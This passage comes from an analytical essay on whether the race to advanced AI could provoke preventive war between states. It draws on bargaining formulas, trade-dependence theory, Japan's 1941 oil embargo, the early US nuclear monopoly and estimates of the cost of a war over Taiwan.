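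The buildings would account for only a modest part of the economic loss from a similar exchange between AI powers. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, report that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 percent of GDP. Replacing everything they built in a year would cost about a week of national output. The lost output would be far greater once AI did much of the country's work. If AI produced half of national income and took two years to restore, the country would lose a full year's income, or 2 percent of the present value of its future income at an annual discount factor of 0.98.

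The war also took a tremendous toll on American munitions and used up more than half of the armed forces' high-end missile interceptors, according to a September summary in CNAS's *Featured Reports*. Interceptors fired at Iranian missiles are not available to defend Taiwan or Japan, so a war against one rival improved the position of others. That gain is part of h in the earlier formula, the share of the prize that passes to third states, and it also belongs in the expected cost of a limited attack. If the gain came to 3 percent of the prize in the worked example, e would rise from 4.9 to 7.9 percent.

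How long the second war has set back Iran's nuclear programme depends heavily on what happened to the enriched uranium and the people who know how to use it. Bombs destroy either less reliably than they destroy a reactor or an enrichment hall. This problem would be much greater in an attack on an AI programme.

### A target that can hit back

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1981, nor did Iran in 2025, and there is little evidence on how a nuclear power would react. In February 1991 Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona and missed. Israel had nuclear weapons but did not retaliate, partly because the United States pressed it not to. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged nuclear-capable bombers at Russian airfields, and Russia responded only with conventional weapons. A limited attack on a nuclear power can evidently stay limited. But neither attack threatened to leave the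 victim permanently behind its rivals, which is the aim of a preventive attack on AI.

If escalation would lead to a nuclear war that destroyed 80 percent of the prize, a 10 percent risk of it would raise e to 8.9 percent. An attack that gained ten years would then make sense only for a state that expected to lose about 49 percent of the total income, which is nearly all of the half that an equal state has.

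Ten years is also a very long delay to expect from destroying computers. If a country's computing capacity doubles every year and it can rebuild at the same rate, destroying 90 percent of it sets the country back only 3.3 years, as with the fast-growing economy described earlier. A ten-year delay would require destroying 99.9 percent. For an evenly matched state, a 3.3-year delay does not justify an expected loss of 4.9 percent, whatever the state fears, unless the delay lets it overtake its rival.

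How hard it would be to destroy 90 percent depends on how widely a country spreads its computing. Mazarr counts hundreds of targets, while Vogt and Kollars expect the construction boom to produce huge campuses that will become high-value strategic targets. Both can be right, because the largest training runs may depend on a handful of campuses for some years while the computing that runs finished models is spread across many smaller sites. An attacker could then stop a rival from training its next model more easily than from using the models it already has.

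Chip factories may be a better target than data centres, because a country that cannot make or import chips cannot rebuild at its old pace. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out that AI chips are made and packaged largely in Taiwan, and that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. Attacking the factories in Taiwan could therefore delay American AI much longer than bombing a data centre in Virginia. But it would also bring in a third country and cut off many other chip buyers, so it would be hard to call limited.

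The same report warns that components from Chinese suppliers could hide surveillance or sabotage tools in American data centres, and that security at leading laboratories is far too weak to stop a determined state. Such sabotage needs no bombers, and the victim might mistake it for an ordinary fault. But an attack that looks like an accident cannot deter anyone. To warn its rival, a state would have to reveal what it had done, and the rival would then search its systems and remove whatever else was hidden there.

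Cyberattacks have so far been less decisive in war than some expected. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still did not disable the country. It adds that even an AGI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. Air gaps can sometimes be crossed. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached isolated machines at Natanz on removable drives and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. This delayed Iran's programme somewhat, but Iran went on to install many more. A data centre that serves millions of customers cannot be isolated, though the machines that train and store the most valuable models could be.

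Finished models are the hardest target. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A government could hide copies in a hundred places for almost nothing. No attacker could be confident of destroying them all, and the victim would need only one copy and enough chips to start again at its old level. A preventive attack therefore has to come before the dangerous model exists, when the attacker has the least evidence that it would be dangerous.

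Progress towards a nuclear weapon can be partly measured. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and test how far it was enriched, and specialists broadly agreed on how much a bomb requires. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI, because counting a rival's chips does not show how good its algorithms are.

### Riding out an attack

If preventive attacks tempt governments because they seem small, one remedy is to make sure they would achieve nothing. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND propose this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They draw on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable as each superpower acquired forces that could ride out a first strike. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering its adversaries' new military uses of AI. Their aim is to avoid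 disaster however the race to AGI turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Mazarr makes a similar but more specific proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It includes dispersing and concealing parts of the AI infrastructure, defending and hardening sites, and keeping spare capacity. He would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that these promises would be weak on their own, but they would be easier to believe if an attack would gain nothing.

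The formula for delay suggests that resilience could be very effective. If backups and spare chips let a country recover within six months, an attack would save the declining state only about 1 percent of what it would lose from the shift overall. Even an attack with losses of just 1 percent of the prize and no risk of escalation would then not be worthwhile. The declining state would have to choose between peace and all-out war, for which the relevant losses are again 40 percent or more.

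Resilience alone does not reduce the shift in power. It protects the rising state's lead, and a rival that can no longer easily slow the rising state's progress may become more desperate. This is why Frelinger and Mueller's second element, countering the other side's AI-enabled weapons, is important. A state that can do this loses less by falling behind, whether or not it can damage the other side's data centres. If both countries followed the strategy, attacks would become less useful and the power shift would be smaller.

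The change would take years, and the years before it is complete could be the most dangerous. A declining state that saw its rival moving data centres underground would know that its chance to attack was disappearing, as with the temporary openings against nuclear forces. The danger would be smaller if both sides became resilient at about the same pace. Dispersal also slows training, which works best when chips sit close together, and a company that must beat its competitors will not accept slower training for the sake of strategic stability unless a government pays or compels it.

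Concealment is the biggest problem for states that want to limit AI by agreement. Katzke (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint if it were confident that the other was also holding back. Hiding data centres protects a country from attack but prevents others from checking that it is keeping its word. Under MAIM, by contrast, the openness that lets rivals verify restraint also shows them what to attack.

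Allowing inspections and protecting data centres from attack do not have to conflict completely. American and Soviet arms treaties let each side count the other's missile submarines without learning where they were on patrol. Data centres cannot move around as submarines do, but governments could declare their locations and rely on numbers, hardening and stored copies of models, rather than secrecy, for protection. Inspectors could then count the chips, and an attacker who knew every location would still gain only a few months.

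## Whether trade will still make war expensive

An attack that destroyed only a few data centres could end trade between two countries for years. Both would lose customers and supplies, in addition to any physical damage. Countries that trade more would lose more, so people often expect trade to help keep the peace.

### What lost trade adds to the threshold

Suppose two states dispute everything they produce, and a war would end trade between them, reducing their output by 5 percent. If trade never recovered, the loss would add 5 percentage points to d, the share of the prize that war destroys. If trade recovered after five years, it would add only about half a point at a discount factor of 0.98.

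| Trade loss | Tolerable shift if war does no other damage | Tolerable shift if war also destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.1 points |
| 5% of output for five years | 0.5 points | 11.7 points |
| 5% of output permanently | 5.3 points | 17.6 points |

Even a permanent loss of trade hurts the winner only if it cannot seize what it used to buy. A state that imports oil might conquer the oilfield and pump nearly as much as before. A captured chip factory would be harder to run, because it needs skilled engineers and a steady supply of foreign chemicals and spare parts. Trade in raw materials should therefore deter a strong state less than trade in complicated goods does.

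For the loss of trade to deter a war, the war must also cause that loss. If a state expects its rival to stop selling to it anyway, it gives up little trade by attacking.

### Whether dependence deters war or causes it

Liberal theorists of international relations count lost trade as a cost of war, so they expect economic dependence to promote peace. Realists, who put security first, answer that depending on a rival makes a state vulnerable, and that it may try to seize what it needs. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* finds considerable evidence for both views.

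The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile the liberal and realist views in a 2015 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*. He argues that dependence encourages peace when a state expects trade to continue and war when it expects to be cut off. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a debate about the book, includes a numerical example. Without trade, a state's output is 100. Trade raises it to 110, but the state specialises, so output would fall to 85 if its partner later cut it off. Liberals usually count only the gain of 10 from trade and realists only the fall from 100 to 85, while Copeland counts the full difference of 25 between 110 and 85.

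Suppose this state could fight to secure its supplies. It has an even chance of winning, and its output would be 105 after a victory and 75 after a defeat, so its expected output from war is 90. If it had never traded, it would stay at peace and keep its output of 100. If it trades and is sure its partner won't cut it off, peace is worth 110, and it has even less reason to fight. But if it thinks a cut-off is more than 80 percent likely, peace is worth less than 90 and it does better to attack.

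Patrick Shea objected to Copeland that a state cut off from trade could go back to making things for itself and return its output to 100. Copeland replied that its rivals would keep growing in the meantime, perhaps to 120. In the original example, the partner's output is 107 while they trade and 95 just after the break. The dependent state's share of their combined output therefore falls from 51 percent to 47 percent at once, and to 45 percent by the time it has recovered. If a state's chance of winning a war matched its share of output, the cut-off would have caused a power shift of about five percentage points. A temporary loss of trade can thus weaken a state's position lastingly, and fear of this is a motive for preventive war.

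Benjamin Fordham, another critic, considers this a more careful version of the liberal argument, since the trade a state loses by fighting was always future trade. Fordham also objects to the evidence. Copeland examined 40 periods between 1790 and 1991, all of which contained or led up to a crisis or war between great powers. This leaves out relationships that stayed calm, where trade may have helped most to keep the peace, such as that between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96. The cases can show that fear of a cut-off contributed to some wars, but not how often trade prevented one.

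Trade can also change how states bargain. If one state becomes more cautious because trade gives it more to lose from war, its rival may press it harder. This is one reason some scholars cited in *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) think trade could either raise or lower the overall risk of war.

### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States, when its troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941. From there they threatened the Dutch East Indies, the only other convenient source large enough to meet Japan's needs. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in response. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), he meant to let some oil through and tighten the "noose around Japan's neck" now and then. Officials in Washington who favoured a harder line refused all the necessary permits,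 and oil shipments stopped completely.

Lehmann (2009) disagrees that the embargo was partly accidental, and argues that the United States had deliberately encouraged Japan's dependence on American oil since the years after the First World War. On either account, the threat to cut off the oil was powerful only while the oil kept flowing, because after the embargo Japan had no American oil left to lose by going to war.

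Japan had enough oil in storage for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought a major campaign. The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from China as well as Indochina. Prime Minister Tojo warned that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

The naval balance was also about to turn against Japan. In late 1941 the Japanese navy had 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage. Japanese planners correctly projected from the two countries' building programmes that this would fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. This is the kind of shift that the theory of preventive war describes. Congress had approved the American naval expansion a year before the embargo, so the embargo did not cause the shift. But it made waiting even worse for Japan, because the Japanese fleet would run out of fuel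 while the United States outbuilt it.

Over a longer period, though, Japan had been rising. Monteiro and Debs point out that its economy grew from 15 percent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940. Their alternative explanation is that a weak state may attack, even while it is rising, because a stronger one is holding back its growth.

In the paper's model, the weaker state invests in production, and the stronger state uses its control over trade and resources to take part of the proceeds. The weaker state can resist only by threatening war, so it keeps a share of each extra unit of output roughly equal to p, its chance of winning, and therefore invests too little. If output grows with the square root of investment, the waste is (1−p)² of the most that investment could have earned after costs. That is 25 percent if the weaker state has an even chance of winning and 64 percent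 if it has a 20 percent chance. War becomes unavoidable when the future waste is greater than the two states' combined cost of fighting.

Like arms spending, this waste reduces the shift in power that peace can survive. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize and blocked trade wasted 8 percent of it every year, the tolerable shift would fall from 11 points to about 2, provided that victory would end the blockage. Monteiro and Debs expect institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) to make war less likely, because they make it costly for a powerful state to single out a weaker one.

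Their model does more to explain why peace looked so bad to Japan than why war looked worthwhile. American industry was about ten times as large as Japan's, and Japanese commanders expected to lose a long war unless the Americans tired of it. Resuming trade might not have brought peace either. Copeland accepts that if a deal had restored Japan's oil supply, Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union. Japan was already fighting for an empire, and the embargo affected whom it fought next and when.

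### What a war over Taiwan would cost

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent today to Japan's oil. Taiwan makes 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which run AI models and smartphones. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. An earlier Bloomberg estimate, reported in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, was $10 trillion.

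Bloomberg's economists estimate that a limited war would reduce output by 11 percent in China and 6.6 percent in the United States through a chip shortage, lost trade and falling financial markets. They assumed that neither country would attack the other's homeland or use nuclear weapons. They also left out any Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets, which would raise the American loss. If every industry that depends on chips stopped, world output would fall by more than 15 percent.

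These losses are enormous for a single year, but they add little to the threshold unless they last. The table applies each country's estimated loss to both countries and assumes that everything they produce is in dispute.

| How long the loss lasts | Tolerable shift if both lose 6.6% | Tolerable shift if both lose 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 years | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
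| Permanently | 7.1 points | 12.4 points |

The losses matter more if the states are fighting over something smaller. Suppose they value control of Taiwan at 5 percent of their combined output every year, and a war would cost them 8 percent of that output. A loss lasting one year would offset a shift of about 3 points in the odds of winning a war over the island, and a loss lasting ten years would offset about 29. The chip industry therefore helps deter a war over Taiwan much more than a war over which country will dominate the world.

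Bloomberg Economics also modelled a blockade and estimated that it would cut first-year output by 8.9 percent in China and 3.2 percent in the United States. How long the losses from a war or blockade lasted would depend largely on whether the factories survived. If they did, exports could restart within months of a blockade ending. A war might damage the factories even if nobody aimed at them, because many military targets are close by, and building replacements elsewhere would take years.

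Much of the damage would fall on countries that had no say in the decision to fight. South Korea's output would fall by 23 percent, Japan's by 14.7 percent and the European Union's by 10.9 percent. These losses deter Washington and Beijing only if they care about them or expect the injured countries to retaliate. But because of these losses, other states would gain less from this war than from one that left the chip supply intact.

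Copeland's argument suggests one way this deterrent could weaken. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although the rules have changed repeatedly. The less China expects to benefit from Taiwan's best factories, the less it would lose if a war destroyed them. It might even gain, because the leading American AI companies depend on the same factories. China would still have its own plants for older chips. Bloomberg's economists expect Chinese manufacturers to be short of about 30 percent of the chips they need, while production of advanced electronics elsewhere would fall by 75 percent. But they also expect China to lose more of its total output than the United States, through the chip shortage and the loss of trade with its main partners.

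Expectations about trade between the United States and China can change quickly. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans*, recall that investors were terrified of tariffs above 100 percent in both directions only a year before President Trump's friendly visit to Beijing in 2026. A China specialist interviewed by Stanford REAP said that Xi Jinping's later visit to Washington preserved the truce but left Taiwan and the threats from AI unresolved.

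### When a trade barrier can keep the peace

Liu and Wen show in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* that keeping a trade barrier in place can sometimes avert a preventive war, so trade does not always make war less attractive.

In the model, a rising state and a declining state divide the income from a shared market. A barrier, such as a tariff or a rule against foreign companies, keeps the market below its full size, and the rising state can remove it at any time. Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war permanently takes the whole market, but the barrier then stays in place forever.

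Suppose the open market would yield 100 a year, and the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall from 50 to 30 percent next year. If the barrier is already gone, fighting now is worth 50 a year on average, before the cost of war. Waiting is worth only 30 a year, because the rising state makes all the demands and will offer no more than its rival could get by force, so the declining state attacks. If the barrier is still there and holds the market to 60, fighting now is worth 50 percent of 60, or 30 a year. Waiting is worth 30 percent of 100, also 30 a year, because the rising state will open the market once it is stronger, so the declining state no longer has a reason to attack.

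In general, let q₁ and q₂ be the declining state's chances of winning now and later. Let μ be the average share of the market that survives in later years if the barrier stays, h₀ the share available this year, and c the declining state's cost of war in years of full income. It stays at peace if

δ(μq₁ − q₂)/(1−δ) ≤ (1−q₁)h₀ + (1−δ)c.

The left side is what the declining state would gain in later years by fighting now. The right side is the most that the rising state can add to the declining state's income this year, plus what the declining state saves by putting off the cost of war. For a very patient state, the left side matters far more than the right, so the barrier has to hold μ to about q₂/q₁ or less. For a fall from 50 to 45 percent, the barrier would need to cut the market by only a tenth.

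The rising state must also prefer this arrangement to opening the market at once and being attacked. In the example it does, because it gives up part of one year's income and avoids a war. The declining state can trust the rising state to open the market, because the rising state will profit from doing so.

The result is consistent with Copeland's view that expected trade encourages peace. The barrier works because most of the gains from trade are still to come and would be lost in a war. A country that leads in AI might likewise offer its rivals access to its best systems after a dangerous transition, on condition that nobody attacks in the meantime.

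The assumption that war makes the barrier permanent is strong, since a winner that controlled the whole market would have every reason to remove the barrier. Liu and Wen say their result still holds if war only makes efficient trade much less likely. The shift in power in their example also takes just one year. If a rival kept gaining for twenty years, the barrier might have to stay for most of that time, and the rising state could lose more trade than it was willing to give up.

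Liu and Wen also write mainly about trade wars, although they allow for military ones. They argue that barriers restrained the United States until China joined the WTO in 2001, and that removing them contributed to the 2018 tariffs. The timing fits, but the tariffs have other possible explanations, including the loss of American factory jobs and a change of president. One case chosen because it ended in a trade war is weak evidence that barriers prevent armed attacks.

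### Trade between automated economies

AGI could reduce trade by making countries more alike. As *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) explains, two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as they differ in what they do relatively well. Suppose an hour's work makes four chips or two magnets in one country, and one chip or one magnet in the other. To make a chip, the first country gives up half a magnet and the second gives up a whole one, so both gain if the first trades its chips for three-quarters of a magnet each. They would gain ten times as much from this trade if AGI made both countries ten times as productive at everything, but nothing if it only raised the second country to the level of the first.

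Of the differences between countries that make trade worthwhile, AGI would probably reduce differences in know-how the most. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) notes that countries have usually found it easiest to move into products that need skills they already have, for instance from cars to electronics. An AGI that could supply the missing skills would let them move into products much less related to what they already make. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) adds that production could move more easily between countries if it no longer needed much human labour, and that each country's advantages could change faster than governments can renegotiate tariffs. A state would then find it hard to predict whether others would still want to trade with it in ten years.

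Mineral deposits will stay where they are, though AGI might find substitutes or better ways to recycle. It is also hard for a country to become self-sufficient in computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, but argue that even it cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They also find that speed matters more than price, since a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over 5 percent of its lifetime value, about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. A country in a close race may therefore keep buying from a rival rather than wait for its own factories. Even if AGI eventually lets states make nearly everything at home, they could still depend on trade through the early years, when a preventive war is most likely.

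Those early years could still become more dangerous if the rising state expects to be self-sufficient soon, because what it would lose in a later war also protects the declining state now. Suppose ending trade would permanently reduce each country's output by 5 percent, and the two losses together would let peace survive a shift in power of about 5 points. If the rising state will no longer need the trade by the time its power has grown, only the declining state's loss still helps keep the peace, and the largest shift that peace could survive falls to about 2.5 points.

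AGI could also create new kinds of dependence. A country might rent much of its AI workforce from data centres abroad, which a foreign government could switch off within minutes. Unlike the oil Japan could store, computing can't be stored for later use. Suppose a country lost 30 percent of its output this way and needed two years to replace the service. The loss would be a national emergency, but it would equal only about 1.2 percent of the present value of the country's future output. If AGI also helped countries replace lost suppliers quickly, trade losses could become larger but shorter, and their short duration would keep their effect on the threshold small.

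There seems to be no good estimate of what two AGI-armed states would lose by ending their trade, and the Taiwan figures are for an economy in which people still do most of the work. Economists are studying parts of this problem. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), for example, is about AI agents and domestic value added, the part of a product's value that a country creates itself.

Dependence is safer when it is mutual. If one state hosts the other's chips and relies on the other's models, neither can hurt the other by breaking off trade without also hurting itself. Each would then have less reason to fear being cut off, and in Copeland's account that fear is what makes dependence dangerous. This protection would weaken if either state secretly stored the models or built spare computing at home, because it could then break off trade with much less harm to itself.

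## Whether governments weigh war costs against power shifts

A state that secretly stored computing hardware would lower its own cost of war, but its rival would keep planning around the old cost, because leaders act on estimates. The formulas predict leaders' decisions only if those leaders estimate both the coming shift in power and the damage of a war, and then compare the two.

### Laboratory tests

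In a laboratory, an experimenter can control whether power shifts and who knows about it. In the political scientist Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), people bargained under the threat of a costly conflict. Conflict became much more frequent when Quek introduced a commitment problem. Under shifting power, he found no significant difference between bargaining with and without private information.

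The first result supports Fearon's argument that a coming shift in power can cause conflict even when nobody is bluffing. The second suggests that better information would do little to prevent conflict once power is shifting, although the experiment was small and could easily have missed a modest effect.

In a related pair of experiments published the same year, Jonathan Renshon, Julia Lee and Dustin Tingley measured participants' emotional arousal by how well their skin conducted electricity. Participants rejected offers when they expected their opponent to become stronger, as the theory predicts, but arousal interfered with their ability to think strategically. The second experiment imitated institutions meant to help states keep their promises, and these helped.

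Participants in such experiments risk little and can know the rules exactly. The results show that people can respond to a coming shift in power when someone describes it to them, but not whether a cabinet can work out the numbers for itself or would take the same gamble when its own cities were at risk.

### Forecasts of power and the start of wars

The theory concerns how leaders expected power to shift, but historical data show only how it did shift. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. When the forecast chance of winning a future war rose for one state in a pair, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

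Bell and Johnson's use of forecasts avoids a weakness of simpler tests. The textbook chapter *Commitment Problems*, for example, checks whether the outbreak of militarised disputes correlates with the power shifts that followed. Leaders could not have known those later shifts, and a dispute can itself change the balance of power. The forecasts are still only a substitute for what leaders expected, because a frightened government may expect a much larger shift than a statistical model predicts.

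Preventive motives can be real even though governments live through most power shifts without fighting, because a shift can raise the risk of war and still leave it very low. If two rivals have a 1 in 500 chance of war in an ordinary year and a coming shift triples it, they still have a 99.4 percent chance of staying at peace that year.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied a narrower set of cases in 2010, in which states attacked or seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear programme between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies were opposed and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. They also seemed willing to accept substantial costs if they thought the threat was serious enough, which fits the idea that governments weigh the costs of war against the shift in power. But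 the formulas don't account for which country is rising, and governments evidently care a great deal about that.

### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. American leaders knew that their monopoly would end, and they regarded the Soviet government as hostile and autocratic. This shift in power seemed more likely than any other to lead to a preventive war, but the United States did not start one.

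Some prominent people wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The forum post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* lists the mathematician John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell among them. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to. President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

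The post attributes American restraint to the extreme cost of a war. That explanation fits 1954 better than 1948, when the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs and little ability to reach American cities. The bigger problem in the 1940s was that an attack might not have won the war. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but it did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

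For patient states, the basic formula depends on how far a state's chance of winning will fall, not on how high it is today. A country that cannot reliably win now therefore has less to lose by waiting. If American planners had expected even odds of victory by 1954, the shift would have been 50 percentage points if they were sure of winning in 1949, but only 10 if they put their chance then at 60 percent.

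American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one less than two months later. Much of the most serious discussion of preventive war came after that test, when the United States had already lost its nuclear monopoly.

In April 1950 a secret policy paper, NSC 68, forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. It considered attacking first but rejected the idea on the grounds that bombing alone would not make the Soviet government give in, and Soviet forces might still come to dominate most of Eurasia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

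The United States chose to offset the shift instead. Its nuclear stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to 1,700 in 1954, and its defence budget roughly tripled during the Korean War. This buildup helps explain why it could wait.

Even so, American officials continued to consider preventive war, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that such thinking was surprisingly common in the government in these years. In his 1953 letter to Dulles, Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the country to start a war at the best available moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to bring on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious menace. The head of the army, General Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would violate American principles.

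By August 1954, cost had become a much stronger argument against preventive war. Eisenhower told reporters that month that such a war was impossible if it left several cities in ruins. Asked whether he had other objections, he said there were all sorts of reasons against it, including moral and political ones. A few months later, the United States formally rejected preventive war as policy.

Allies were another obstacle. American bombers depended on bases in Britain and elsewhere, and the Soviet army would have invaded Western Europe first. When Truman suggested in late 1950 that he might use the atomic bomb in Korea, Prime Minister Attlee flew to Washington to discuss it.

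It is hard to tell how much morality mattered, because moral objections, expected damage and doubt about winning all weighed against war. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that a norm against preventive war had real influence on American leaders. The best evidence is that officials raised moral objections in secret documents, where they had no public to impress. But neither president ever had to choose between those objections and a reliable victory with little damage. Doubt about winning is probably enough to explain American restraint in the 1940s, and by 1954 the expected damage could also have been enough. Moral objections and allied resistance made an already unattractive war harder to propose.

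*AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that a leading state would have even less reason to attack a rival close to AGI than Truman had to attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, because several countries can now retaliate with nuclear weapons. That is right about an open attack on a nuclear power. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks and sabotage, which could do more to stop an AGI project than they could have done to stop the Soviet bomb.

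### Acting on a mistaken belief

The CIA's forecast was wrong in a direction that probably helped keep the peace, but a mistake in the other direction could start a war. Karl Mueller stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: weapons that other states cannot resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A leader who believed in any one of them might expect a very large shift in power. But Mueller thinks leaders tend to avoid wars they know to be very risky, so deterrence should work about as well as it does now unless they come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

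Chinese leaders might not want to stop an American AGI project. Mueller suggests that they could let American companies do the pioneering work, copy the results through espionage, and expect China to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. According to Delaney, influential people in China have been more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. But they warn that the same complacency could lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. One impressive demonstration could also end this complacency, which makes it a fragile basis for peace.

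In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asks whether people who advise governments should still explain how powerful AI might become if leaders who believe them are more likely to attack, but does not settle the question. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, but admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it and more influence over public opinion than the American government has.

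Sarah Kreps fears the years before AGI more than its arrival, because governments that cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend may assume the worst. She cites the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster progress would be safer if governments could see enough of it, for instance through published test results and information on how much computing each project uses.

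Miles Brundage objects in the same collection that racing leads developers to neglect safety and security. He and Kreps also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A government that consulted Kreps would have planned for a very different power shift from one that consulted Brundage.

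### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash offer the most direct assessment of preventive war over AGI. Their framework has four variables, which Clark quotes from a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The variables are what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is. Conflict here includes a future in which the rival makes excessive demands without fighting.

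The formulas already include the shift, the effectiveness and the cost. The inevitability of conflict is an additional factor, because the basic formula assumes that a stronger rival will use all its bargaining power. A state that expects its rival to show restraint has less to fear from the same shift.

Burdette and Demelash expect leaders to be most tempted to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that change will be rapid, and that the first state to adopt AGI will keep its lead. If AGI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

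One reason may be that the attackers differ in what they know. Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, so that peace could survive a shift of up to 11 points in the chance of winning. A state that already has AGI has seen what AGI can do. It has an 80 percent chance of winning now and expects a 50 percent chance once its rival catches up. That shift of 30 points is above the limit, so under the basic formula the state attacks.

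Now suppose a state without AGI has even odds of winning a war today, and its odds would fall to 20 percent if its rival's AGI project succeeded and proved as powerful as enthusiasts say. This is the same 30-point drop, but the state thinks it has only a 30 percent chance of happening. The expected drop is 9 points, so the state stays at peace. The state with the monopoly may also have lower war costs, which would widen the difference between the two states' incentives to fight.

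The closest precedent is the United States, which had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. The strongest practical reason for that restraint was that the monopoly did not give the United States a reliable way to win a war. An AGI monopoly that provided one would remove that reason.

### Uncertainty about both numbers

When a power shift is uncertain, a patient, risk-neutral government should compare the average shift it expects with the tolerable shift. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and one has an AI project that will either make it certain to win a future war, a shift of 50 percentage points, or change nothing. The table shows how likely the 50-point shift must be before the other state prefers to attack.

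| Share of the prize that war destroys | Attack if the chance of a decisive shift is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 33% or more | Never |

A government that puts the chance of a decisive shift at 15 percent should attack if it expects war to destroy 5 percent of the prize, and stay at peace if it expects 10 percent. Few governments could defend estimates this precise. Two groups of advisers could therefore study the same rival and reach opposite conclusions without either making an obvious mistake.

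The two uncertainties may also be connected. For instance, AI that could disarm a rival would shift power and make a later war less destructive. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war today would destroy a fifth of it, so fighting at even odds is worth 40. There is an even chance that AI will make the rival certain to win a future war. That war is equally likely to destroy nothing or 40 percent of the prize.

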